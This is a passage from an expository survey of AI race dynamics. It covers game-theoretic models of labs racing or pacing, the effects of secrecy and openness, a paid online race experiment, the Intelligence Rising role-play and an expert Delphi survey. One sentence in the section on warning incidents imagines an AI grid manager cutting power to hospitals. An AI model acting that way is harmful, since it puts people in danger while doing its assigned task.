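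A common rule still removes most of the risk, but the risk is smaller to begin with. The main cause of the gap also changes, from the contest for the prize at 75 percent to the risk to others that each lab ignores at 25 percent. The cause affects which remedies would work, because sharing the prize would weaken the contest without making any lab take into account the harm it might do to others.

The last two rows are averages because the two causes strengthen each other. When three labs each count only a third of the hazard, any private gain from speed weighs three times as much in their decisions. In the 75 percent case, removing the contest alone lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If every lab already counted all the hazard from its own research, the risk would be 33 percent, and then removing the contest would close only 39 percent of the original gap. In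 the 25 percent case, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if done first and 20 percent if done second.

The comparison does not show whether labs would race less in a safer world, because Gan refits *k* each time so that labs still put half their computing power into research. At the 25 percent baseline, the refitted contest is much weaker, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by only about 1.1. Below a baseline of about 12 percent, no value of *k* works, because the danger is so small that discounting and the externality are enough to push research above half of labs' computing power, even if speed does not improve their chance of winning the prize.

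### One lab's restraint against a common rule

A cautious lab could slow down on its own. In Gan's three-lab case, if one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three labs. A milder limit adopted by one lab also achieves a similar fraction of what it would if all three adopted it.

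| Research share | Rivals' response if one lab adopts it | Risk if one lab adopts it | Risk if all labs adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Most of the benefit comes from the lower hazard of the restrained lab's own research. If its rivals did not respond, the risk would still drop to 61 percent, because one of the three sources of hazard would almost disappear. The rivals' slower pace contributes only the last four points. An 18-point fall in the chance of catastrophe is very large, so one lab's caution matters in this model. But this result depends on the assumption that each lab causes a third of the hazard. If the fastest lab caused nearly all of it, restraint by one of three equal labs would do much less.

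When one lab holds back, its rivals do not always slow down too. They are more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But a further month's lead may also become more valuable to them, which is a reason to speed up. For a small amount of restraint, the first effect is larger only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of labs. The prize has to be more than three times that value with three labs, and more than eight times with four. In a more hopeful model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, competitors respond to a convincing commitment to slow down by slowing down too, and all of them can end up better off.

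The commitment has to be convincing because the restrained lab would gain by abandoning it. At 0.06 percent, another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent that would persuade a racing lab to wait. A promise by all three labs would be no more stable unless somebody could enforce it. This is the problem in the fifth step of the argument for instability.

Rules requiring safety research would also reduce risk less than a common rule on speed. If every lab had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety research, the labs would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which is all that would remain. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If the labs also had a common limit on speed, it would fall to 4 percent. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but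 sets no limit on speed.

### Publishing every finding

Open publication could slow a race without limiting anyone's research. If every lab immediately published its discoveries about AI capabilities, all the labs would work from the same knowledge and reach each milestone together. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve its odds of winning.

Publication would also remove the externality in Gan's model. One lab's extra research would move the shared frontier forward by 1/*N* as much as if every lab had done the same. It would therefore bring the lab's own profits forward, and raise the shared hazard, by 1/*N* of the full amount. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the lab would weigh them as the whole industry would. The hurdle would again be *r*, and average research would fall to 0.06 percent, as under the common rule. Removing only the contest,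 while labs kept separate frontiers, would leave average research at 0.33 percent.

Gan describes this as an ideal that real releases do not reach. If labs published with a three-month delay, a lab could still hold a three-month lead, which at Gan's value of *k* multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.25. Labs might also withhold their best results. And foreign competitors could read what domestic labs published, so a country that wanted to stay ahead might forbid publication.

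The model also keeps the number of labs fixed. In practice, published findings, like published weights, would help new builders enter as costs fall. Open publication might therefore calm a race among a few companies with enormous data centres but make proliferation worse.

### Where more rivals need not race harder

A developer with no rivals has less reason to cut corners on safety, so adding a second developer usually makes AI development more dangerous. The effect of adding more competitors after that depends more on the details of the model.

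Gan's main calculation divides a fixed total hazard among the labs. Each new lab therefore makes the existing labs responsible for less of the danger, which is one reason they all speed up. Gan also considers a case in which every lab adds the same hazard, so six labs at a given speed are twice as dangerous as three. As more labs join, each lab's responsibility for its own hazard stays the same, but its share of the prize shrinks. With the baseline numbers, the hurdle is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so each lab races hardest when there are three. The total risk still rises with every lab from one to five, because the hazard each new lab adds outweighs any slowing by the others. This second version seems more realistic for accidents that start inside a single lab.

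*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models a competition in which each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger in the competition, but if any player's limits are looser than some unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Because only the loosest limits affect the risk, a player that is stricter than its rivals gives up strength without making anyone safer. All players therefore end up with the same limits. This result differs from the one in Polborn's later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda.

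Let *v* be the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and let *a* measure how decisive a small advantage in strength is. If the risk rises in a straight line as limits loosen, the probability of a catastrophe is

1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + *v*/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)*av*)].

If winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe (*v* = 0.1), the risk is highest with two players and falls as more join.

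| Players | Weakly decisive advantage (*a* = 3) | Strongly decisive advantage (*a* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A catastrophe is equally bad for a player however many others it kills. As the group grows, the harm a player risks by being reckless therefore barely changes, but the benefit shrinks, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat nine rivals than one. In an ordinary externality problem such as pollution, by contrast, each person in a larger group bears a smaller share of the harm and so pollutes more.

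Two features of the model make this result less reassuring. First, the figures describe the safest of several equilibria. There is always another in which everyone abandons all restraint, because no player can reduce the risk by being careful alone. Second, the risk depends entirely on the player that most wants to win, and Polborn keeps that player's *v* the same as the number of players grows. In practice, a larger group is more likely to include someone unusually reckless. If the group grows from two to five and one newcomer values winning twice as much as the original two, the risk in the strongly decisive case rises from 42 to 48 percent.

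Competition may even make firms too slow to launch. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can either launch an AI system early or test it privately first. A launch reveals whether the system is safe and, because the two systems are similar, gives the rival evidence about its own. When being first brings a large advantage and private tests are accurate, both firms may launch too soon. When private tests are poor, each may prefer to wait and learn from the other's launch, so fewer firms launch early than would maximise their joint profits. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. If the first failure could be irreversible, firms would learn much less by letting a rival go first.

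## When rivals slow down together in formal models

Racing is not always the only equilibrium, even among rivals who care only about themselves and cannot enforce a promise. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. A developer that races against a pacing rival takes the whole prize, and if both make the same choice, they share it. There is no danger if both pace. If anyone races, there is a probability *q* of a disaster, which destroys the prize and costs each developer 100. The average payoffs are:

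- 50 for each developer if both pace
- 100(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 100 − 200*q* for a developer that races alone
- −100*q* for a developer that paces while its rival races
- 50(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 50 − 150*q* for each developer if both race

| Risk of disaster | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% if anyone races | 50 | 60 | −20 | 20 | Both race |
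| 30% if anyone races | 50 | 40 | −30 | 5 | Both race or both pace |
| 30% with one racer, 60% with two | 50 | 40 | −30 | −40 | Both pace |

At a 20 percent risk, a developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore race and get 20, although each would get 50 if both paced, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 30 percent, a developer still does better by racing if its rival races, but by pacing if its rival paces. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. If a second racer raises the risk from 30 to 60 percent, a developer does better by pacing, whatever its rival does.

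For pacing to be the only equilibrium, a second racer must raise the combined risk from 30 percent to more than about 53 percent. Two independent risks of 30 percent combine to only 51 percent. At that level, each developer would still race if it expected the other to, because racing would yield −26.5 and pacing would yield −30.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* concludes that universal acceleration is the unique equilibrium of AI development, and many people call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In this example, that is true only if the risk is low. If the prize is worth *W* and a disaster costs *D*, both pacing is an equilibrium when

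*q* ≥ *W* / [2(*W* + *D*)].

The threshold is 25 percent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 5 percent if it is nine times as bad. If pacing meant giving up the prize instead of sharing it, the thresholds would double to 50 and 10 percent. A developer that takes the possibility of extinction seriously could therefore be in a stag hunt even if it thinks a disaster is unlikely.

In a stag hunt, nobody has to enforce an agreement to pace, but each developer must be confident that the other will keep it. At a 30 percent risk of disaster, a developer should pace only if it is at least 78 percent sure that its rival will. The required confidence falls to 50 percent at a 40 percent risk, and to 33 percent at a 50 percent risk. It rises if developers also fear defeat. For example, if being beaten by a rival meant a loss of 100 even without a disaster, a developer would need to be 91 percent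 sure at a 30 percent risk. The rivals also have to agree about the danger. If one puts the risk at 20 percent, it will race regardless, and a rival that puts it at 30 percent will then race too.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Real developers can change speed as they watch one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that do this while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds a threshold set by that research. If either firm exceeds it, both face a shared risk of disaster, which can grow as the more advanced firm moves further ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

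Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When a firm develops at top speed, its own profits grow at rate *α* and its rival's shrink at rate *β*. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant *h* everywhere above the threshold. Two comparisons then decide which equilibria exist:

1. If both firms race instead of moving along the threshold, each goes faster by 1 − *g*, and their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If this is more than *h*, they prefer to race. Either firm can also secure at least the racing payoff by racing alone, so no agreement to pace forever would last.
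2. A leading firm that slows to the speed of safety research gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* and avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. If *h* is more than (1 − *g*)*α*, it gains by slowing down even if the rival never does, so both racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between these two values, both racing and both pacing are equilibria. If *α* is 50 percent a year, *β* is 40 percent, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can, the firms will race when the hazard is below 5 percent a year and pace when it is above 25 percent. At a hazard of 10 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent, each firm gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profits if both pace and 6.7 if both race. But a firm that paced while its rival raced forever would get 2.5.

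Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. It makes racing less dangerous, which weakens the reason to pace, but it also reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing, and the second effect is stronger. If safety research moved at 80 percent of the firms' top speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 2 and 10 percent. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers later in a race.

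The firms in this model care only about profits, so they may race when everyone else would want them to stop. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, they race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 33 percent. The most profitable form of cooperation may not be safe either, since Fudenberg and Koh show that in some conditions both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by staying at the threshold.

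In pacing, a firm that is ahead waits for the other to catch up, and then they advance together at the speed of safety research. The leader agrees to this only if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one example, waiting for a rival that never slowed down would earn the leader about 1.5 percent less than racing from the start. The firms can also deter cheating by threatening that if either breaks the pace, both will race from then on.

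If capabilities start far above the threshold, both firms keep racing under the same strategies. They would give up growth by pausing, and their existing systems would remain dangerous until safety research caught up. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before the gap becomes large.

### Secret progress inside companies

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough months late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between building a model and deploying it, and the rival first sees the model at deployment. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Its rival can then race too but can never close the gap, because both firms are then moving at top speed. With the same illustrative numbers as before, the longest lag at which pacing survives depends on the hazard.

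| Hazard per year | Equilibrium without a lag | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Both race | None |
| 6% | Either | 6 months |
| 10% | Either | 2.4 years |
| 20% | Either | 9.4 years |
| 30% | Both pace | Any |

The lags in the table depend heavily on the assumed profit rates, but the general pattern is that secrecy is most damaging when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Even at a 30 percent hazard, both firms racing is again an equilibrium once there is a lag, under the looser definition of equilibrium used in this part of the paper. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could counter this by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

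### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that can stop development but cannot restart it. In their model, the danger comes only from advancing the frontier, as if a disaster would occur at some unknown level of capability. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, and the hazard eventually outweighs the profit from further progress, they stop at a definite point. Beyond that point, each firm would stop if the other did, and each knows that its rival would see it stop and do the same.

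The point at which firms stop can still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop once the risk of disaster reached 44 percent. Two equal rivals could continue until it reached 78 percent, because each profits from being slightly ahead. Good information prevents an endless race in this model, but the rivals are still less cautious than a single firm would be.

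If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, even an endless race can be an equilibrium. A firm that stops first loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to disaster until the rival notices. If that takes too long, neither firm wants to stop first, and a disaster eventually becomes certain.

Each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. If trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. The required confidence in the stag hunt example works in much the same way.

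### When developers copy whoever does best

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to imitate those who have done better rather than calculate an equilibrium. Two developers compete over many rounds for a large final prize and earn a smaller income along the way. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers move at a higher speed *s* but have a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out their gains.

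A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or follow a conditional strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival's previous move. Suppose the race is short, so the final prize matters much more than income along the way. Measured as the prize won per round, the average payoffs are 1/2 for each of two safe developers, (1 − *p*)*s*/2 for each of two unsafe ones, and (1 − *p*)*s* for an unsafe developer whose safe rival gets nothing.

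1. Developers are better off if all are safe when 1/2 is more than (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.
2. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer averages 1/4 and an unsafe one 3(1 − *p*)*s*/4. Imitation therefore favours safety only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If carelessness makes a developer 50 percent faster, the risk thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers would be better off if all were safe, but imitation spreads unsafe development. Above 67 percent, an all-safe population could resist a single unsafe newcomer, as in a stag hunt. But until the risk reaches 78 percent, imitation is still more likely to move developers toward unsafe development than away from it.

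The conditional strategy does not change these thresholds in a short race. By the time a player using it responds, the unsafe rival is one round ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Retaliation works better in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* because the firms there earn profits continuously and have more to lose from a long race.

Larger groups are more likely to include a developer who ignores safety, and one is enough to beat the safe developers to the prize. Safe developers therefore rarely succeed in large groups, so few others imitate them. With five developers, the threshold above which imitation favours safety rises from 78 to 94 percent.

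In a long race, income along the way matters more than the final prize, and the safe strategies usually prevail. The conditional strategy does better than unconditional safety if unsafe work is hard to detect. Han and colleagues find that developers may be too cautious when the risk is low, and that a regulator should then encourage them to move faster. But welfare in this model is the developers' average payoff, so the result does not show that faster development would be good for anyone else.

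These conclusions also depend on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) model the same race on different networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. The results barely change when every developer has the same number of competitors, but unsafe development becomes less common under almost all conditions when a few developers have far more connections than the rest. Regulators might therefore influence a whole industry by concentrating on its best-connected companies.

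The payoffs in these models can differ from those of a standard prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment, based on Han's model, in which two unsafe players earn more per round than two safe ones. Mutual safety has the higher payoff only because the risk accumulates over the whole race.

### Whether a warning incident would slow the race

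Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that a limited disaster would not by itself slow the race between developers, although many people hope it would frighten them into cooperating. For example, an AI system managing an electricity grid might cut power to hospitals to balance the load.

In Tan's model, two states decide when to deploy an AI system that could give them lasting dominance. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deployment, *D* the loss that each state suffers in a disaster, and *π* the probability that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, the leader expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The advantage of leading is therefore

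*πV* − *I*.

The loss from a disaster, *D*, cancels out when a state compares deploying first with waiting, because both states suffer it whoever deploys first. A warning that makes *D* look larger therefore gives neither state a reason to wait. If each state thinks its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, the extra benefit of going first even rises with *D*, from 10 when *D* is 100 to 40 when *D* is 400.

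Tan's result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. The two-player example gives the same result when a developer expects its rival to race, because racing then improves its payoff by 50(1 − *q*), however bad a disaster would be. But if the rival is willing to pace, the size of the loss matters. At a 20 percent risk, a warning that raised the perceived loss from 100 to 400 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each developer would pace if it was at least 44 percent sure that the other would.

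A warning could therefore make restraint possible without causing it. Developers would need a way to show each other that they had slowed down, and they would need to draw similar conclusions from the accident. If each developer blamed it on a careless competitor, each might become more eager to win.

Tan agrees that a warning could help if it led governments to change the payoffs. If rivals shared the prize equally, neither would gain by deploying first. Liability for the winner could also remove the incentive to deploy too soon. But when one winner takes everything, the threshold for racing equals the threshold for profitable deployment only if the private liability is as large as *D*. Developers would have to put up money or insurance beforehand, and this would probably cover only a fraction of the loss.

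### Whether rivals should know how far the others have got

Models differ on whether openness makes a race safer. In Armstrong's model, teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. But if each team knows its own, the effect of revealing it to the others depends on how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge lowers the risk when skill matters little (*µ* = 1) but raises it from 3 to 10 percent when skill matters much more (*µ* = 5).

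Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, trace much of the disagreement to luck. In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins, so if two teams know they are almost level, each can win by dropping one more precaution. Emery-Xu and his co-authors give the weaker team some chance as well. If two states perform at levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

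*e*^(*mk*₁) / [*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)],

where *e* is the usual mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, the result is a coin toss. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 percent. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's.

When capabilities are public, rivals that learn they are far apart compete less, but rivals that learn they are close cut corners. In the paper's main example, the first effect is stronger when *m* is below 6, so public information makes the race safer than if each state knew only its own capability. When *m* is above 6, public information makes the race more dangerous. Knowing no one's capability, not even one's own, is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but a developer can hardly avoid learning how good its own systems are.

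The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles. The United States believed it was behind and had built 40 by 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4. By contrast, the American government learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that its rival was slightly ahead, and it hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a moderately hostile state that trails its rival will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

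Emery-Xu, Park and Trager question another of Armstrong's assumptions, that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each state has less control over the total risk and becomes more careless. In the two-player example, by contrast, a second source of danger could make pacing the only equilibrium. The results differ because Emery-Xu, Park and Trager divide a fixed responsibility for safety between the two states, whereas in the example a second racer adds to the danger.

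These results are consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy undermines pacing, because they concern a different kind of information. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each team chooses its precautions once, so learning about a rival can only change how hard the team competes. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can use information about a rival's progress to check whether it has kept the agreed pace, and they can respond later, so the prospect of discovery deters cheating.

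More openness does not always help, even when rivals can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, and only a larger improvement restores it. Tan also warns that verification is most useful early, when a leader can use it to confirm that its rival is years behind. Near the end of the race, a lagging state may learn through verification that it is about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system in response.

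The case for openness is therefore strongest when rivals have agreed on a limit, can detect violations quickly and have time to respond. Without an agreement, publishing a ranking of close competitors could make them less careful, especially if a small lead would decide the race. An inspector could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each developer had stayed within the limit. But if all the developers went right up to the limit, they would still end up level, which in Armstrong's model is the most dangerous position if the agreement breaks down.

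## How people behave in simulated races, and what experts expect

Formal models assume that rivals calculate their interests or copy whoever earns most, but real people may do neither. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han therefore turned Han's theoretical race into an online game played for money. They preregistered their predictions, recording them before collecting any data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

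### A race for two pounds

The experimenters recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research, and paired them at random. Each player ran a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice, earnings and progress. The game had these rules:

- A Safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5.
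- Two Safe players earn 1 point each in that round, and two Unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one player is Unsafe, that player earns 2.4 points and the other 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on it has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the average race lasts nine.
- The player who has moved further wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who finish level share the prize.
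- A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who loses the race faces no such risk.

Each pair played under only one of the three maximum risks. The table gives the average earnings, in points, of players who make the same choice in every round.

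| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

When the maximum setback risk is 10 percent, Unsafe earns more points whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, the game resembles a stag hunt, because players who never switch would do best by matching each other. But players could switch, which made an occasional Unsafe choice very tempting. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe once would beat a player who was always Safe by half a step, with a setback risk of only 10 percent. The winner would earn 99 points on average instead of 59.

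The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people, starting from the second round. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in their preregistration that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, but the gamble they picked did not predict how they played.

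The experimenters added the 10 percent version after seeing that people in the first two had not behaved as the model predicted. Players in it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This difference is hard to interpret, because 69 percent of these players came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of those at the 60 percent maximum. Regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk show no clear difference between the three groups.

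People also responded much less to earnings than evolutionary models usually assume. The researchers' model predicts almost no Unsafe choices at the 90 percent maximum if players strongly favour strategies that pay well. It came close to what people did only when the researchers assumed that earnings barely affected which strategies players imitated, and that players sometimes changed strategy at random.

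### Copying a rival and falling behind

The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han used logistic regression to look for other patterns. This method estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a choice, which are the chance that a player makes it divided by the chance that the player does not.

The clearest pattern was that people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so. In the fullest version of the regression, the coefficient for this effect is 0.607, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8. If a player chose Safe in the previous round and would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe, that chance rises to 65 percent after the opponent chooses Unsafe.

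The evidence that people take more risks when they are behind is weaker, although the experiment's title emphasises it. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often in the raw data, but in the fullest regression the effect depends on what both players did in the previous round.

| Choices in the previous round | Estimated change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | +34% |
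| Only the opponent Unsafe | +8% |
| Only the player Unsafe | −16% |
| Both Unsafe | −19% |

The estimate for two Safe players is just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), but only if the regression includes each player's first choice in the race. A regression that assumes position has the same effect in every situation shows no clear effect. The effect is hard to detect partly because a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent. Habitually careless people therefore tend to be ahead, which can hide any tendency to take risks when behind.

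These findings are exploratory, because the researchers did not preregister them. The researchers could examine past choices, positions and combinations of both, so some patterns are likely to look significant by chance, and the usual tests overstate certainty. The finding about opponents is more robust than most, since it appears in every version of the main regression that includes the opponent's last choice. But the coefficient falls to 0.28 (*p* = 0.057) in the type of regression that the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players tended to choose Unsafe throughout.

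The regression also does not prove that one player's choice caused the other's. An opponent who chooses Unsafe may be reacting to something the player did two rounds earlier. An experiment could test for causation by pairing people with a computer that chooses Unsafe at random.

Earlier experiments make both patterns more believable. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, many people copy their opponent's last move, and their attitude to risk is a poor predictor of whether they cooperate. Fernández Domingos and Han also review several decades of experiments on contests, in which people often took greater risks when doing so helped them outdo others, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the reward. Someone who has fallen behind in a race for a single large prize is in all three situations. But the results also vary with the rules, gender and whether people won or lost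 their previous contest.

Most contest experiments leave out the tradeoff that matters in an AI race, where a risky choice speeds up progress now but adds to a later danger. Fernández Domingos and Han mention a 2002 patent-race experiment by Daniel Zizzo as a partial exception, because its players competed repeatedly without knowing how the technology or the race would develop.

### Private risk and a single rival

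In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas a careless AI developer could also harm its rivals and everyone else. A shared risk might make players more reckless, because each would bear only part of the harm it caused. But it could also make them more careful, because answering a rival's Unsafe choice with another would add to a danger both already faced. The experiment cannot show which effect is larger.

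When risk is private, a player who stays half a step behind also cannot suffer a setback. This is partly why, when the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player can do well by starting Safe and then copying the opponent. Dropping out offers no such protection in models where the race could cause a catastrophe that hits every firm.

People chose Unsafe more than half the time even though they alone would bear the loss, so carelessness does not depend on the harm falling on others. But Unsafe choices also earned more in every round, and every group played against a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the carelessness came from competition. Measuring that would require a group that could earn the same rewards for speed without having to beat anyone.

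The experiment also had only two players in each race, so it cannot show whether races with many rivals would be less stable than races with a few. With one opponent, a Safe choice is a clear signal to the only other player. In a larger group, one player's Unsafe choice might lead all the others to choose Unsafe too. Suppose that people respond to any Unsafe choice by a rival, and that each rival independently chooses Unsafe 58 percent of the time, the average in the experiment. A player with one rival would see an Unsafe choice in 58 percent of rounds, and a player with four rivals would see at least one in 97 percent. If people responded to the majority instead, additional rivals might make little difference.

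Finally, the players were members of the public competing for £2 over about 20 minutes. Executives have more to lose and more time to think, but investors and governments also urge them on. It is unclear whether executives would be more or less careful than the players.

### Playing companies and states

Role-playing games can include more of these pressures, but they lack the controlled conditions of an experiment. The best-known game about AI races is *Intelligence Rising*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge describes its current form as a training workshop for present and future decision-makers. Participants play elected officials and their AI advisers in major states, or chief executives and senior staff of leading technology companies, and try to act as these people might over the coming decades.

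Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a session typically has four teams, representing governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Larger groups can add Google or another company. The game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to shorten it further had not worked. The creators also built an online version but find the in-person game more instructive.

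*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) identifies twelve recurring patterns in how the games unfold and how players behave, based on the experience of the people who run the sessions. Technology companies usually end up racing one another while emphasising safety to governments. Espionage and cyberattacks are common, and teams struggle to cooperate. Several teams often reach radically transformative AI at the same time, which leads to a multipolar outcome that the paper describes as "winners take all rather than winner takes all".

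Frequent ties in the game are evidence against a single winner only to the extent that real AI development works like the game. The designers decide how fast technology advances and what each team can do. If their rules make it easy to catch up, several teams will finish together however they play. Players may also race because they have come to a game about an AI race, and facilitators may remember the most dramatic sessions best.

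For the same reasons, the game's results cannot be used as probabilities for real outcomes. If nine sessions out of ten ended with several winners, the 90 percent would apply only to that kind of player under those rules. Running a hundred more sessions would make the figure more precise but no more applicable to the real world. The game also cannot show whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because it is usually played with the same number of teams. To test that, the designers would have to run otherwise identical sessions with, say, two, four and eight teams, and assign players to them at random.

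The game's creators had more modest aims from the start. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an early form of the game after 30 events, recommends role-play for exploring plausible futures, identifying critical decisions, educating participants and finding gaps in research. The game's recurring patterns can help find such gaps. For example, deterrence by sabotage requires states to know what their rivals are building, so the frequent espionage in the game is a reason to study how much real states could learn by spying. If teams want an agreement but fail to reach one, the point where talks break down may suggest what a formal model has left out.

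### What 272 specialists expect

People who study AI risks have also estimated the danger from competition. In the largest recent effort to collect these estimates, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries in late 2025 to assess 24 kinds of risk. Alexander Saeri, who led the effort, also co-authored the paper on Intelligence Rising.

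They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Experts can learn from one another and clear up misunderstandings without knowing which view comes from someone famous. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

Participants rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and 68 rated competitive dynamics. The survey defined this risk as AI developers or states racing for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. This definition is close to the third step of the argument for instability, in which competition rewards speed over caution.

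For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a comparable harm to rights, democracy or privacy. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments continue as usual, and once assuming that both make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

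| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

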